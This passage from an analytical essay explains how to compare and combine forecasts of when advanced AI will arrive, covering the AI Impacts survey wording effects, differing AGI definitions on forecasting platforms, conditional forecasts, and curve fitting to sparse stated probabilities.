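Repeating a question exactly avoids this problem. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The 2019 follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues is harder to compare with these because they reworded or altered many questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

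### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between the two milestones is much larger. In the 2023 forecast, the median date is 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a difference of 69 years. This order is odd. HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation, so if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it. They acknowledge that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A respondent might think, for example, that a surgeon's job involves more than its separate tasks, but that would have to make an enormous difference to add most of a century to the forecast.

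The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022, so chance doesn't explain it. It also appears in the raw answers, so the calculations didn't create it. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The gap's exact size is less certain. Under the fixed-years wording, the median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years, the longest period on the form. Most of these respondents never indicated when they would reach 50%, so the analysts had to estimate that date from curves.

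The gap between the milestones also depends on which probability is compared. The published 10% dates are only ten years apart. Adamczewski recalculated both curves by the original method and obtained the dates below. His 50% date for FAOL was six years earlier than the published one.

| Chance of arrival | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 |
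| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 |

The year 2843 results from averaging the respondents' curves and is no one's considered estimate of when the last job will become automatable. Many respondents gave FAOL very little chance even in the distant future, which keeps the average curve low for centuries. Adamczewski found that the respondents' FAOL probabilities for 2100 split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The HLMI curves show no such split. A single median date describes the FAOL answers especially badly because few respondents held a view in the middle.

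#### The possible explanations

The FAOL and HLMI questions differ in what came before them as well as in their definitions. Before respondents dated FAOL, they dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last automated, and date that too. People answering about HLMI did none of this. Thinking about particular jobs may have pushed the FAOL dates later by bringing obstacles to mind. Also, someone who has just dated the hardest job to automate they can think of has little reason to give an earlier date for all jobs together.

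The hard jobs they had in mind were mostly not manual. When the team sorted the suggestions into standard categories, computer and mathematical occupations came first with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues also raises the idea that respondents might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. If robots were the main obstacle, electricians and plumbers should have appeared near the top. But healthcare includes a good deal of physical work, so the list doesn't rule the idea out.

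Another difference is the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question included. People who expect a war or an economic collapse could ignore that possibility when dating HLMI but not when dating FAOL. A short calculation gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose the two milestones are really the same and the instruction is the only difference that matters. If *d* is the chance of a major disruption before year *t*, then

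P(arrival by *t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(arrival by *t*, given no disruption),

because an arrival in spite of disruption can only add to the left-hand side. Rearranged, this says that *d* must be at least 1 minus the FAOL probability divided by the HLMI probability. In Adamczewski's figures for 2051, FAOL has a 20% chance and HLMI at least 50%, so *d* must be at least 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. For 2110, the figures are 50% and 80%, and *d* must be at least 37.5%.

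Respondents would thus need to think it more likely than not that something will seriously disrupt science by mid-century. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it seems unlikely that they are on average, so the instruction probably explains at most part of the gap.

Respondents may also have thought of adoption instead of feasibility. Companies could go on employing people for decades after machines became better and cheaper, because of laws, habits or customers' preferences. Both definitions tell respondents to ignore this, but the words "occupation" and "labor", unlike "task", may bring to mind people losing their jobs. The mistake is easy to make even with the definition at hand, as the summary by Sarma and colleagues shows. It could also explain the cluster of respondents who put the chance of FAOL near zero in 2100, since someone who thinks people will always keep some jobs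 has reason to answer "never". Doubt that AI could do the work would explain the cluster equally well.

Grace and colleagues suggested the adoption reading based on their experience testing the questions. The 2025 journal version drops both this reading and the idea about physical work from its discussion of the gap. It keeps the explanations based on the preceding questions and the missing instruction, along with the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does.

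#### What the random assignment can separate

Because the team assigned the milestones at random, the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered about HLMI and those who answered about FAOL. But every FAOL respondent got the new definition, answered questions about occupations first and saw the version without the instruction, so the results show only the combined effect of these three differences.

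The comparison between fixed years and fixed probabilities is cleaner because the milestone, its definition and the surrounding questions are the same for both halves. To test the larger gap as cleanly, a survey team would have to vary these one at a time. Some respondents could date FAOL without first answering about single occupations, and others could date HLMI without the instruction about disruption. The adoption reading is harder to test because it depends on how respondents understood the questions rather than on the wording. One way would be to ask the same people both when machines could do every job and when they will actually do so.

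Another estimate in the survey might help to choose between the dates. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues report that extending this progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years until an area reaches human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the figure describes a typical area, and HLMI would not arrive until the slowest area reached human level. The calculation also ignores acceleration, which would make the true time shorter.

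Adamczewski thinks HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question and that analysts should combine the answers. When he does this and also changes the averaging method, he gets a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement. He argues for it partly because he finds that reports of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, and readers who know only "2047" won't know that a very similar question produced 2116. But 2073 is decades away from both groups' own median dates, and anyone who thinks that tasks and occupations really differ would want to keep the two figures separate.

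### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the 50% date was now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The gap between the milestones had shrunk to 56 years, the first time in four surveys that it was below 60, but the survey team again says the reason for the gap is unclear.

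This time the team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed 472 respondents, nearly a quarter, whom it had invited by mistake. A record of the survey should give the sample size as 1,580, since the dates are based only on the remaining responses.

The survey's summary describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents in 2023. The delay before publication can also mislead. The 2042 forecast dates from the end of 2024, when 2042 was 18 years away. A database that files it under September 2026 would make it look as if the researchers expected a wait of about 16 years.

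Portfolio also reports the survey team's warning that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. The team finds respondents through their publications, and these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. Having too few of these researchers may make the survey's dates later. Portfolio mentions a different expert panel whose median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do. But company heads have their own reasons to sound optimistic, and their employees may not share their views, so this difference doesn't show how far the missing researchers would have moved the date.

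### Which people answer

Individual researchers' forecasts differ by far more than either wording effect. In 2023, among those asked to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away in Adamczewski's table, and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. Many researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

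With such a wide spread, a survey's median date could easily depend on who responds, and the 85% who didn't answer in 2023 might have held different views. The team looked for signs of this and found that most groups had responded at similar rates and that any bias it could detect would not change the results much. Researchers who had published at the two conferences covered in 2022 also had very similar opinions to the full sample from all six. But these checks only work for characteristics the team could observe. It couldn't observe people's opinions about AI timelines before they took the survey, which is why the vague invitation matters.

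#### Where the respondents studied

Respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest of the respondents. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues report that graduates of Asian universities gave significantly earlier dates than graduates of North American ones in all three surveys up to 2023, so the difference is unlikely to be the result of one unusual sample.

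Unlike the wording effects, this gap does not come from random assignment. People who studied in Asia may also differ from the others in age, the kind of AI they work on, where they work now and how they understand a long English definition. Any of these could account for some of the 11 years. Better knowledge of the field is not an obvious explanation, since both groups publish at the same venues. We also can't say that the Asian graduates are too optimistic, or the others too cautious, without knowing when HLMI will arrive. The gap does show that the mix of respondents matters, so people collecting forecasts have a practical reason to record it.

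The mix of respondents can still affect comparisons between surveys. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a survey's date moves in proportion to that mix. If the share who studied in Asia rose from 20% to 50% between two surveys, the date would move about three years earlier (0.3 × 11 years), even if no researcher had changed their mind.

#### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on political and economic questions that were settled within months or a few years. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

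The 14-year gap may mean that the experts knew more about AI, or that the superforecasters were better at resisting excitement about it. We can't tell from the two dates alone. Superforecasters have earned some trust in their judgment, but a record on short-range questions is weak evidence of skill at dating an event decades away. Experts have studied the technology, but people often choose to study a subject because they already think it important. Experts who join a tournament about threats to human survival may also take advanced AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

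The AI Impacts survey of the same summer gives a reason to doubt that expertise explains the difference between the groups. Its respondents, published AI researchers, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. That date matches the superforecasters' and is 14 years later than the tournament experts'. The match may be a coincidence, because the questions were different, and the first part of this section shows how much that can matter. Still, an article about 2022 could have given the experts' date as either 2046 or 2060, depending on which experts the journalist had asked.

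More recent forecasts reverse the order of the groups. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that began in April 2026. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters and experts gave almost identical forecasts, 3.5 and 3.4 hours, for the longest tasks that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026.

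The change of order is evidence against assuming that superforecasters always give later dates than experts. It doesn't prove that they now expect advanced AI sooner than experts do, because this milestone is much narrower and nearer than the one in the tournament. A collector who adjusted superforecasters' dates by subtracting the 14-year gap seen in 2022 would move their 2028 forecast to 2014, which has already passed.

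## When do two forecasts concern the same event?

Survey teams can measure how a definition affects forecasts by randomly assigning different definitions to respondents. People who combine forecasts from different sources can't do that, so they have to read each forecast's definition. One forecast of "AGI" may be about a system that passes four tests, and another about a system that outperforms nearly every office worker.

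### What has to happen, and who decides

The table below compares six milestones that often appear side by side in collections of forecasts. Two come from Metaculus. The criteria for the easier one, "weakly general AI", are those of the Metaculus question earlier titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces Metaculus' criteria for the harder one. The AI Futures Project forecasts two more, the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described the abilities it expects of "powerful AI" in a March 2025 submission to the US government. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for an April 2026 survey of its expert panel.

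| Milestone | What has to be true | Kind of event | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a Turing test (judges try to tell it from a person) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, scores 90% on a language-understanding test, beats three quarters of students in SAT mathematics, and explores all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Capability, dated by its first public description | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles it; in a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote |
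| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assembles a model Ferrari from instructions, averages 90% on a broad knowledge test, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer | Capability, dated by its first public description | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or a vote by the same kind of committee |
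| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Capability, measured by what one company would prefer | No one named |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | No one named |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | AI equals the intellectual capabilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Capability | No one named |
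| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Capability, commercial availability and a price limit | A majority of the institute's panel |

None of these milestones requires people to use the AI widely or the economy to change. The institute's definition comes closest, because the system must be for sale within a price limit, but it doesn't require anyone to buy it. Transformative AI is a different kind of event because it is defined by its effect on society. It could arrive years after all six milestones, or before some of them.

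Secrecy can also make the dates differ. If a company built a general AI system in 2029 and first described it publicly in 2030, the Metaculus date would be 2030. A forecaster who had predicted that the capability would arrive in 2029 would also have been right.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a milestone that deliberately depends on deployment. She calls it a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could go on copying themselves if every human died. The milestone would not have arrived if AI had all the necessary abilities but people still built and repaired the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees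 with her about something important. She thinks the milestone could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten, though she expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

#### Forecasts of what a panel will say

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, who make forecasts every month. In the AGI question, panelists give the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The event they forecast is therefore an agreement among experts, which could come some time after the system itself. The institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so the vote is hypothetical for most of the dates in the forecast.

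A forecast of how a panel will vote can be misreported as the probability of an event. In 2025, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the mistake. An expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario would also answer 23%, but may think rapid progress has almost no chance of occurring. The institute has since corrected its wording. The AGI question of 2026 doesn't have this problem because panelists gave a probability.

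A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In the main text, the system only has to beat the 90th percentile of human performance, but it must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation and within a cost limit. Anyone who copied the footnote's definition into a database would be recording a forecast of something closer to TED-AI.

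### When one date limits another

Forecasts of different milestones can still be compared if one milestone cannot arrive without the other. If any system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then B arrives no later than A, and for every date *t*

P(B has arrived by *t*) ≥ P(A has arrived by *t*).

If A cannot arrive before B, a forecaster's median date for A should be no earlier than their median date for B, so either date sets a bound on the other. The AI Futures Project used to forecast a "superhuman coder", which it describes as similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2030 at the time. If he had also been asked about the automated coder, he should have given 2030 or earlier, so a database can record that bound as `[..2030]`.

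A forecaster's date for one milestone can limit only that same forecaster's dates for other milestones. Lifland's date for TED-AI puts no limit on Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder, because the two men may disagree.

The next table applies the test to several pairs from the definitions above.

| If this has arrived | Must this have arrived? | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | Automated coder | Almost certainly | Coding is a cognitive task, although "virtually all" allows exceptions |
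| Institute's AGI | Automated coder | Probably | The leading company's engineers may be better than the 90th percentile, and the other 10% of tasks may be essential |
| Institute's AGI | TED-AI | No | Top experts are better than the 90th percentile |
| TED-AI | Institute's AGI | No | A company could keep the system to itself or charge too much |
| Powerful AI | Automated coder | Not necessarily | Brilliant research in computer science is different from the daily work of an engineering team |
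| TED-AI | First general AI system | No | Assembling a model car takes more than cognitive skill |
| First general AI system | Weakly general AI | Not strictly | The tests are different |

In most pairs of definitions, neither implies the other, usually because each includes something the other leaves out. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes closest to implying all the rest because it covers every task, including physical ones. But even HLMI could exist without anyone announcing it or putting it on sale.

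With an added assumption, a forecast for one definition can sometimes set a limit on the forecast for another. Suppose a forecaster has a median date of 2032 for TED-AI and is sure that companies will sell any such system, cheaply enough, within two years. The forecaster's median date for a system that meets the institute's definition is then 2034 or earlier. The date when most of the panel would agree could be later. The assumption belongs in the record, because someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the limit.

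The inequality can also reveal that two forecasts are inconsistent. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. It lists a 27% chance that "AGI is achieved before 2028" and a 23% chance that "AGI achieves human-level cognitive tasks" by December 2028. If these were the same event, the later deadline could not have the lower chance. Either the definitions differ or the forecasters do, and the page gives no definition of AGI that would show which.

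The same page shows a 49% chance of AGI before 2030, 68% before 2035 and 77% before 2040. These figures look like a distribution of arrival dates, with a median around the beginning of 2030, but readers cannot tell what "AGI" means here without tracing the figures back to the original questions.

### Two dates from one platform

Two Metaculus questions show how much the definition alone can matter. In copies of the site's question list from 26 July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other. A journalist could have cited the first question to report a Metaculus forecast of AGI in 2028, or the second to report one of 2032.

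Three months later, in a copy from 26 October, Metaculus forecast the milestones for 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. Both dates had moved, but they were still more than three years apart.

The criteria give good reasons for a gap. Metaculus describes the tests for weakly general AI as easy for a typical college-educated person. The tests for the first general AI system, as Manifold reproduces them, need only be possible for "at least some humans". They include building the model car, which requires a robot, and an adversarial Turing test in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants. Both milestones require a unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so a bundle of specialized programs would not count.

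Despite the names, a system that meets Metaculus's criteria for general AI won't necessarily meet those for weakly general AI. To qualify as weakly general, a system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a system trained on much of the public internet may well have seen more. Such a system could build the car, pass the knowledge test and write the programs required for general AI, yet not qualify as weakly general unless the judges were lenient. A Metaculus forecaster who gives an earlier date for weakly general AI is therefore expressing a belief about how events will go, and a database shouldn't treat that order as a rule.

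A question's number or web address is safer to store than its title, because the title can change. Someone who copied "Metaculus: first Artificial General Intelligence system" into a spreadsheet years ago recorded a forecast of what Metaculus now calls weakly general AI. A reader who sees that entry today would probably match it with the harder milestone, and the predicted arrival date would seem to have moved back by years when only the title had changed.

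Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in October was 28.1 months. Adding this to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, so forecasters oddly appear to expect superintelligence before an AI that can pass exams and assemble a model car.

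Probably few of them do. Only 357 people had forecast the interval, and they may expect faster progress than the 1,800 who had dated weak AGI. Adding medians is also unreliable, as Scott Alexander's forecasts showed. And a superintelligent system might have no robot to build the car with. The three medians come from different groups of people, and perhaps no single forecaster holds all of them.

Two figures can have identical resolution criteria and still not be comparable. The Manifold question resolves the same way as the Metaculus one, but Manifold's "expected" date of 2036 is an average, while Metaculus shows a median.

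### Forecasts that depend on a condition

In the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Recording 2050 without this condition makes the experts look more confident than they were.

The condition can be removed by multiplication. For any date before 2100,

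P(arrival by *t*) = P(arrival before 2100) × P(arrival by *t*, given arrival before 2100).

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The institute did not publish that date, but it must lie between 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls in 2057 or 2058. A comparison with Metaculus, whose distribution includes the possibility of no arrival, should use this later date.

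Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 conditional on that, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20.5%. Part of the difference between these estimates, made four years apart, may be due to a change of judge rather than to anything about AI. In 2022, the question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, whereas the later question is judged by a panel.

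#### Why the medians don't multiply exactly

The multiplication is exact for one person, but the institute's figures are medians across many people, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The following example uses three invented panelists.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050, without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
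| Emil | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Farah | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Goran | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. The error disappears if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person is then in the middle each time. Real experts may be fairly close to this, since someone who is confident of AGI this century probably also expects it sooner. The 40% is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the panel didn't give that figure. The institute could calculate a better one by multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median.

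The panel's experts disagree enough for this to matter. When the institute asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) by 2040, the top quarter of experts said at least 81% and the bottom quarter said 30% or less.

#### As fast as technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. The group doesn't say how likely this is, so readers can't remove the condition by multiplying by its probability.

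The forecasts still set an upper limit on the real-world chance that a milestone arrives by a given date, because a deliberate slowdown can delay it but is unlikely to bring it forward. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, assuming no such slowdown. If a reader accepts his estimate and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown before then, the reader's probability without that assumption should be between 30% and 60%. It would be 30% if every slowdown occurred in a future where the automated coder would otherwise have arrived by January 2030, and delayed it past that date.

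If slowdowns are equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, the minimum rises to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). But governments and companies have more reason to slow down when AI is advancing quickly, so the reader can't rely on the higher minimum.

Older forecasts from the same group are harder to classify. Before August, the group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The forecasters have since admitted that they had hardly thought about the matter and that some of them were assuming the opposite. They have also edited the materials to match the condition they adopted in August, so a person who looks up an April forecast today could easily attach that condition to it. "Condition unclear" would be a more accurate entry for the April forecast.

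In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident of having additional safeguards. The August forecasts were conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible. On a strict reading, the pause broke that condition within weeks, so a missed date would not count against those forecasts.

The group's November wording avoids some of this by ruling out only a "substantial" deliberate slowdown. A brief pause at one company probably wouldn't be substantial, and a year-long pause at all the leading companies surely would, but the wording doesn't settle the wide range of cases in between.

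Forecasts made during a pause are ambiguous in another way. "As fast as feasible" could mean full speed from the day of the forecast, or full speed throughout, as if the pause had never happened. The difference is small for a pause of a few weeks but could be a year or more for a long one. A database that records when the assumption starts would let readers tell which meaning the forecaster intended.

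A forecast can be tied to a condition instead of a date. Metaculus forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 7.41% a year five years after AGI. This forecast has no calendar year until someone decides which definition of AGI it uses, and the platform's forecast dates for its own two AGI milestones were three years apart.

### "Never" and "already here"

Some answers don't name a future date. Forecasting platforms usually combine "never" with "very late". An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) puts 2.3% of the probability after 2200, and an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) puts 1.7% after 2199. Each figure includes the chance of "never", which could be anywhere from zero to the full figure.

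The remaining 20% in the institute's forecast also combines several possibilities: that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that it arrives but most panelists refuse to recognize it. This figure can't be compared with the 1.7% on Metaculus because the Metaculus cut-off is a century later.

A database needs a separate value for "never", because a blank would look like a missing answer and a placeholder such as 9999 would distort any average. When analysts rank forecasts to find the median, "never" comes after every date. Someone who gives "never" a 60% chance has no median date, but may still have a date by which they think advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that date is worth recording.

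In an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, 23 of 103 researchers (22.3%) said AGI was "already here". It is unclear what those 23 people took AGI to be. This is a larger uncertainty than the margin of error, which would be about eight percentage points either way even for a random sample of 103.

Under some definitions, AGI has already arrived. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that Google DeepMind's 2023 framework has five levels of AGI, and that ChatGPT and Gemini already belong to the lowest, "Emerging AGI". OpenAI's charter uses a much more demanding definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it did not meet that definition,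 because it still failed at tasks such as running a profitable vending machine.

Cotra didn't find the argument over whether AGI is already here very interesting, because the term is so vague. She suspected that many people who say it is here would find it absurd to expect a self-sufficient AI population within ten years. If she is right, a chart of AGI dates would give these people the earliest date even though they are more cautious about the future than some forecasters with later dates.

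A forecast on a platform can also give some probability to the AI in question being "already here". In the October copy, Metaculus's 25% date for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This makes sense because the official date is when a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judges confirm only later that it met the criteria. Some forecasters may believe that such a system was already public. Others may have made their forecasts before September and not updated them since.

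Leaving out the "already here" answers makes a survey's median date later, and leaving out the "never" answers makes it earlier. With 103 respondents, the median is the 52nd earliest answer. Since 23 people chose "already here", that is the 29th earliest of the other 80 answers. If an analyst deletes the 23, the median moves to a point between the 40th and 41st of those 80. Storing "already here" as `[..2026]` keeps these respondents in the count without inventing a date for them, but the record should note that they may have meant something different by "AGI" from the other respondents.

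## How can forecasts in different forms be put on one scale?

Forecasts of the same event often come in different forms. Karnofsky stated three probabilities for transformative AI, Metaculus publishes a full probability distribution over arrival dates, and many people give only a median date. To compare the probability of arrival by 2050 across these forecasts, an analyst has to estimate figures that some forecasters never stated. An analyst who wants a single combined forecast also has to choose a way to average them.

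In a 2023 literature review, the research group Epoch AI summarized ten well-known forecasts, five from explicit models and five from the judgment of individuals or groups. Where a forecast lacked a figure needed for the summary table, Epoch estimated it from a fitted curve and printed it in italics, which are easily lost when someone copies the number.

### From a few points to a whole curve

Epoch used the gamma curve, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years as

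*F(t)* = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*, with the integral running from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

The shape *k* determines whether the probability comes early or builds up slowly, and the scale *θ* stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total 100%.

Karnofsky gave probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted only the 2060 and 2100 points. Anyone can reproduce the fit.

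1. Turn the dates into waiting times. Counting from 2022, the year 2060 is 38 years away and 2100 is 78 years away.
2. Find the shape. The second waiting time is 2.05 times the first, and this ratio depends only on *k*, because *θ* stretches both equally. A shape of about 0.5 gives the right ratio.
3. Find the scale. With that shape, *θ* has to be about 167 years for the curve to reach 50% after 38 years.
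4. Read off the missing figures. At *t* = 8 the curve gives 24%, the chance by 2030. In the other direction, it reaches 10% after little more than a year.

Epoch's published figures give a probability of 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050, reaching 10% in 2024 and 90% in 2241. The next table sets them beside what Karnofsky said. The 32% for 2036 comes from the calculation above, and the last column shows the result of reading "more than 10%" as exactly 10% and fitting the first two points instead.

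| | Karnofsky's statement | Curve through 2060 and 2100 | Curve through 2036 and 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | none | 24% | 3% |
| By 2036 | more than 10% | 32% | 10% |
| By 2050 | none | 44% | 33% |
| By 2060 | about 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By 2100 | about two thirds | 67% | 89% |
| 10% date | before 2036 | 2024 | 2036 |
| 90% date | none | 2241 | about 2103 |

Karnofsky never stated the 24% or the 2024, which both come from the curve. The 32% for 2036 is consistent with "more than 10%", but someone who believed the chance was 32% would probably have said "almost a third". The curve also makes the first year the most likely one, with a chance of about 9%, which Karnofsky is unlikely to have had in mind. This happens with any gamma curve whose shape parameter is below 1, because the curve is steepest at the start.

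Epoch had reason to drop a point, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. The curve in the last column is much more plausible for the 2020s, but it puts the chance by 2100 at 89%, far above Karnofsky's two thirds. Epoch warned that it expected its extrapolation to miss important aspects of his beliefs.

Some forecasts can be compared without fitting a curve. Karnofsky and the AI Impacts survey of 2022 both put the 50% date at about 2060. Epoch's table also gives 10% dates, 2024 for Karnofsky and 2029 for the survey. Karnofsky's is an extrapolation, whereas the survey asked half of its respondents directly for a 10% date, so the five-year gap may not mean that he expects transformative AI sooner. His statements imply only that his 10% date comes before 2036 and that his probability for 2050 is between 10% and 50%. An analyst can compare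 those limits directly with other forecasts.

#### Other curves

The choice of curve matters most where the forecaster gave little information. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted lognormal and loguniform curves to the sources behind his forecast. For the earliest of three dates, one combined forecast gave 8% with lognormal curves and 18% with loguniform ones. For the latest date, it gave 77% and 80%. Another combined forecast, a plain mean, gave 19% for the earliest date with either type of curve. The critique found Karnofsky's numbers in line with the fitted curves but objected that he hadn't said how much weight he gave each source.

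Simple formulas can fail outside the range of the data. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* gives forecasts from a team chosen for its strong forecasting record. One commenter on the post proposed the formula log(*y* − 2022)/2 − 0.15 for the chance of AGI by year *y*. With logarithms to base 10, this gives a reasonable 30% by 2030, but also a negative chance before 2024 and more than 100% after 2221. The commenter knew that a better curve would have to level off.

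In his reanalysis of the AI Impacts surveys, Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass exactly through every stated point. The same method would use all of Karnofsky's numbers. But it can't show what Karnofsky thought about 2030, because any rising curve from zero today to his figure for 2036 fits his words equally well.

Gamma curves also can't represent a chance that AGI never arrives, because they all approach 100% over time. For a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, the analyst can fit the curve on the assumption that it arrives, then multiply the curve by 0.8 to remove that assumption.

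### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 1% chance by 2035 and another gives it 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, where the odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Here the odds are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%.

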